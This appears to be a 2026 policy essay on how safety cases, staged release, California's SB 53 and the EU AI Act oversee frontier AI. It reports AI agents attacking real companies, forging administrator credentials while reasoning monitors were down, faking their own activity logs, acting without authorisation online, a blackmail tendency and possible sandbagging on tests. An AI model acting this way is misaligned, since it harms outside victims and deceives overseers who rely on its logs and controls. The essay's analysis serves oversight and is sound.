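AI systems may also help find better training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a test not used in training, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. But public tests already measure these faults, and the greatest worry about powerful systems is a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

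Another experiment, from Anthropic, shows how much a model's generalisation depends on what it has already learned. Researchers first taught two models different descriptions of their values, then trained both on identical examples of preferences about cheese. The two models drew different values from the examples and applied them to subjects such as art and transport. A developer could use this effect to steer what a model learns, but an inspector who saw only the cheese examples could not tell which values the model had picked up.

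Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view and the findings of Kutasov and colleagues can both be right, because he is giving an overall judgement and they measured particular methods on particular tests.

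The 2026 break-ins support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 attacked real companies during hacking tests run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

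Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. In May 2026, they also thought models were not yet capable enough for faults like a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. If they were right, the limits of models' abilities currently provide part of the public's protection, which will shrink as models improve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) similarly calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

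### Safety cases

A developer could also combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that Aguirre would accept from developers seeking to avoid strict liability. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that nuclear power plants already need one, and suggests that AI developers might have to submit one before a large training run. It would cover the model's expected abilities and risks, the company's security, and its plans for testing. Regulators might later gain the power to refuse permission, as they can for rocket launches and some biological experiments. They could also delay a release until the developer ran more tests or added safeguards.

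The simplest safety case is that a model is too weak to do serious harm. This is convincing for a small model that can barely write a working program, even if nobody knows what it would do if it were more capable. Developers can't use this argument for the models that supporters of limits worry about.

For those, the developer would have to rely on safeguards. It might argue that an agent won't steal customers' data because the model would refuse, access controls would block the attempt, and a monitor would shut the agent down. If each safeguard fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. The developer could support each 1-in-100 figure with 300 failure-free tests, for a total of 900, instead of the three million needed to support the combined figure directly.

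The reduction in testing is not justified if one event can disable all three protections. If that happens once in 1,000 attempts, the true failure rate is about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the developer calculated. For example, an agent that obtained an administrator's credentials might be able to change the access controls and switch off the monitor. Several protections failed together at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents forged such credentials while the system for monitoring their reasoning was not running. A reviewer would need to look hardest at whether the protections fail independently, and the 900 tests provide almost no evidence about that.

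### What aviation and medicine learned from use

People who want AI development to continue can reply that no technology has started with full assurance of safety. Airlines carried passengers for decades before anyone could promise today's level of safety. After two Comet jets broke apart in 1954, killing 56 people, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they designed aircraft.

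Regulators approve drugs before all their side effects are known. Companies test a new drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then often a few thousand. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the 3/n rule shows only that it probably affects fewer than one in 1,000 people. Doctors discover rarer side effects after approval, when far more people take the drug.

An AI developer could release a model in stages, first to a few hundred customers and then to many more, and stop if something went wrong. This also answers the objection that testing relies on guessing what people will ask, because the requests come from real customers.

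Expanding a model's use in stages, based on its record so far, still exposes the public to risk. Suppose a model completes 30,000 tasks without a serious failure, and its developer then allows ten times as many. The upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000, so the next 300,000 tasks could include about 30 serious failures. If the model completed those without a serious failure, another tenfold increase could again include about 30. Many people would accept that risk if a serious failure meant a customer's lost files, but even one failure at any stage would be too many if it meant an epidemic.

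Methods that AI developers don't have also contributed a lot to aviation's safety record. Showing a failure rate of one per billion hours by testing alone would require 1,000 aircraft to fly non-stop for about 340 years, so aviation also relies on inspecting how engineers design and write the software. Levy and Perl report that no commercial airliner is known to have crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's main software standard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. Nobody can write a full specification for a large neural network, or read its weights to see whether it follows one.

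Mathematical proof can't yet show that a powerful AI system is safe. Researchers have proved safety properties for a small collision-avoidance network, but Levy and Perl put the practical limit for such methods at a few thousand neurons.

Learning from use also takes time. An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months. Evidence about the old model applies to its successor only as far as the two behave alike. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

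The early stages may also harm bystanders. CFG cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian during road testing in 2018, after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look too cautious. AI testing can affect outsiders even when a public body runs it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

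Staged use is therefore a good alternative to limits for dangers that show up as small, visible failures and that a developer can stop by withdrawing the model, but not for a model that could help kill thousands of people the first time something goes wrong. A regulator could allow staged release only for models whose worst plausible failure was tolerable, but it would have to rely on capability tests to find out what each model could do, and a model that can recognise a test might deliberately do badly on it.

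## Whether the rules change what companies do

A safety law is worth having only if it makes companies do something they would not have done anyway. By early December 2026, the EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied for 16 months and SB 53 for 11, so both have a track record. The EU's duties on high-risk AI systems have not started, so most claims about their effect are forecasts.

### California's first year

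SB 53 got companies to write new documents. In December 2025, the month before the law took effect, Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, in addition to its existing voluntary policy.

The law has produced much less information about incidents. The state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027, so the public doesn't know whether any developer has filed a report. OpenAI apparently had no duty to file one about the break-in at Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

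A late change to the bill partly explains this. According to the California State Assembly, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The break-in could therefore count only as deception that showed a greater catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the greater risk is the hardest part to establish, because the attack hurt nobody and did limited financial damage.

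They also point out that the law is circular, because officials often need the details of an incident to tell whether the developer had to report it. Even a developer that does report can supply little more than the date and a short summary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their investigation later in the month of the hearing, after the official there had given his assessment. METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like evidence of deception.

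In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, against dangers such as a model sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

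OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A prosecutor may struggle to prove that a developer broke its own rules if the law lets the developer write them vaguely.

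Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions, because the law contains no systematic way to check compliance. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

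Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has taken the strongest action so far. His office had been building up its AI expertise since at least February, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in mid-November.

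California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

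The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than frontier AI. This gives some support to Perault's view that existing law already covers a lot of harmful conduct, although SB 53 may still matter in the case because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and he knew about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. If neither company had disclosed it, he might have had nothing to investigate.

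### How strong the frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Two researchers at SaferAI, a safety organisation, did the first scoring and two others checked it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. SaferAI had helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42, which scored 24%.

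A low score does not mean a company broke the law. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describe them as an aspirational benchmark. For example, they wanted each company to define the most risk it would accept, and every company scored below 25% on that. The EU's code expects something similar, but SB 53 does not. The scores measure what companies promised, and what they do may be better or worse. Before SB 53 took effect, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

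*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies and compared each change with the company's own explanation. Eight of the revisions came with an explanation, and in those Zhu counted 392 changes to what the companies had committed to do. The explanations omitted 30% of these changes entirely, and for another 34% gave only a rough idea of which kind of commitment had changed.

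The table combines the two studies, using the largest revision that Zhu traced for each company.

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Meta | 21% | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
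| Microsoft | 18% | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI | 16% | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |
| Naver | 10% | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold that mentioned doubling the pace of AI research. It dropped the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The 75% excludes new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, just under half of all changes were weakenings.

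Companies also failed to identify 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write explanations of the changes may be keener to describe what they added. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, including for Anthropic's documents, and no other person coded the changes independently.

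To see whether SB 53's duty to justify material changes had an effect, Zhu also compared three revisions finished before the law took effect with five finished afterwards. The share of changes without a clear explanation rose from 60% to 67%, and the share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%. These differences are weak evidence because there were so few revisions, but there is no sign that the duty made companies more open. A company can satisfy the duty by explaining in general terms why it changed its framework. Zhu would require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which would take developers little effort.

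### The EU's code after sixteen months

The signatories of the EU's code of practice include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, yet it added 57 commitments to its framework in the 2026 revision, more than any other company in Zhu's study. This is weak evidence that signing doesn't make companies more careful, because Meta may have been catching up and still has to obey the Act itself. It does show that whether a company signed is a poor guide to whether its promises are getting stronger or weaker.

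Mistral would be a better test. It promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues found in late 2025 that it had not. If it has since written one for the Commission, the code is probably part of the reason. The code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the Commission, but outsiders may see only a summary.

Neither study scores companies against their legal duties. The Commission could do so more easily than anyone else, because signatories must send it each framework update within five business days and explain what they changed and why. Its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet produced a public finding that either company broke the rules.

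### Why compliance does not show an effect

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, two years before Newsom signed SB 53. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty companies had promised to publish one and twelve had done so. Laws such as SB 53 require much the same thing, so a developer could comply with most of SB 53 by carrying on as before. Even perfect compliance would therefore be almost no evidence of what the law had achieved.

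Companies can change their behaviour because they expect a law, so a comparison that starts when the law takes effect would miss those changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, when the EU was finishing its code and California was debating SB 53. Some of these companies may have been preparing for those rules.

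A law could also work by stopping companies from abandoning what they already do, though this effect would be hard to see because their behavior would stay the same. Eight of the twenty companies did not keep their promise to publish, so voluntary commitments need some support. But Zhu's figures suggest that SB 53 has not stopped developers from loosening their commitments.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a law changed what a company did. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model to wait for stronger security controls, after the model reached a critical level of hacking ability. SB 53 may have prompted the pause, because it makes a developer's framework binding. But OpenAI had that framework before the law, its agents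 had attacked Hugging Face the month before, and investigators were asking questions. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that by the autumn, companies were also starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework from the White House.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to meet stricter security standards. It said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a rule might protect the public and also OpenAI from smaller competitors. Whatever its motive, a company that has already paid for a safeguard loses little by supporting a law that requires it. If California passes such a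 law, OpenAI's compliance will again be no evidence that the law changed what the company does.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside large banks. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

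No law required either arrangement. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by reporting that. The Illinois audits start in 2028 and cover only whether a company has complied with that state's act. The EU's code comes closest to requiring such arrangements, because signatories should normally involve independent evaluators in assessing their most capable models, but it does not call for giving outsiders the same access as employees.

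Anthropic and OpenAI can both withhold some of what their evaluators find. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Each of its assessors also works within an agreed scope, which may be the more important restriction because it can keep matters out of a report without any redaction. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although its staff had noticed irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

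These arrangements suggest that companies will sometimes give outsiders access without a statute requiring it, but they don't show that companies would do so without any government pressure. OpenAI's announcement came in the same month as California's lawsuit, while Congress was considering a bill that would require licensed verifiers. The companies can presumably also end the access, which a bank can't do with its examiners. A legal duty might matter most if an evaluator found something that a company badly wanted to keep private.

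### What the risk tiers are likely to cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The study it had commissioned gave a first-year figure of €216,000 to €319,000 for a small company. The second estimate is probably so much higher because it includes setting up a quality management system from scratch, which a medical device maker would not need to do but a start-up that sells hiring software might.

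The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, used the same study to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, objected that the estimate applied the costs of high-risk systems too widely and ignored what companies already did. Their objection seems right, since the high-risk duties don't apply to most AI. But the Commission's estimate of a few thousand euros looks far too low for a small vendor that sells a high-risk product.

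All these figures are forecasts made in 2021, before legislators finalized the duties or added concessions for small firms. Better figures won't be available until companies comply.

There is little evidence on whether companies were preparing before the EU postponed the duties. The large industrial company that Schnitzer and colleagues studied was at least testing a way for its staff to classify AI systems. But the official standards weren't ready, so even a willing company would have had to guess some of what it had to do. Companies that waited also benefited from the postponement. A vendor that had paid for compliance by the summer of 2026 was well over a year early, and may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

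### The bans

The EU's bans on uses such as emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2025. No fine appears to have become public. Several member states were slow to appoint the authorities that would impose fines, so the lack of fines could mean that companies are obeying the bans or that nobody is checking.

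The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no banned products among the 559 German start-ups it classified. That could mean the ban worked, or that start-ups had never sold such products or didn't advertise them. Some companies had dropped them before the ban. HireVue, an American company that sells software for job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. HireVue's decision followed public criticism and can't be credited to the ban.

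### How to measure an effect

A researcher could estimate a law's effect by comparing companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't, before and after it starts. Suppose covered developers completed 70% of their promised safety tests in the year before the law and 85% in the year after, while other developers went from 60% to 70%. Then 10 points of the covered developers' 15-point improvement probably had some other cause, and the law's effect would be about 5 points. This works only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the law.

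That assumption is doubtful for frontier developers, because the companies above the threshold are the richest and most closely watched. Uncovered companies may also copy covered ones, which would hide part of the effect. There are also very few developers to compare. If a law covered three of six developers, those three would be one of 20 possible groups, so even if every covered developer improved more than every uncovered one, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 20.

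Researchers could still learn more by measuring what developers do instead of studying their documents. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and say California needs to get enough information about serious incidents. Useful measures would include how many days a developer took to notice a breach, what share of its training runs it monitored, and how many of its promised tests it finished before release. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could start recording these well before the first Illinois audits in 2028.

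Risk tiers should be easier to study because they will cover far more companies. To test the rules on hiring tools, a researcher could submit pairs of CVs that differ only by, say, a two-year career gap, and compare the scores. The researcher would test tools sold in the EU and comparable tools sold only elsewhere, both before and after the duties start in December 2027. The first round would have to take place soon, before vendors start changing their products to comply. Older versions that remain exempt would need separate results, since vendors have no duty to improve them.
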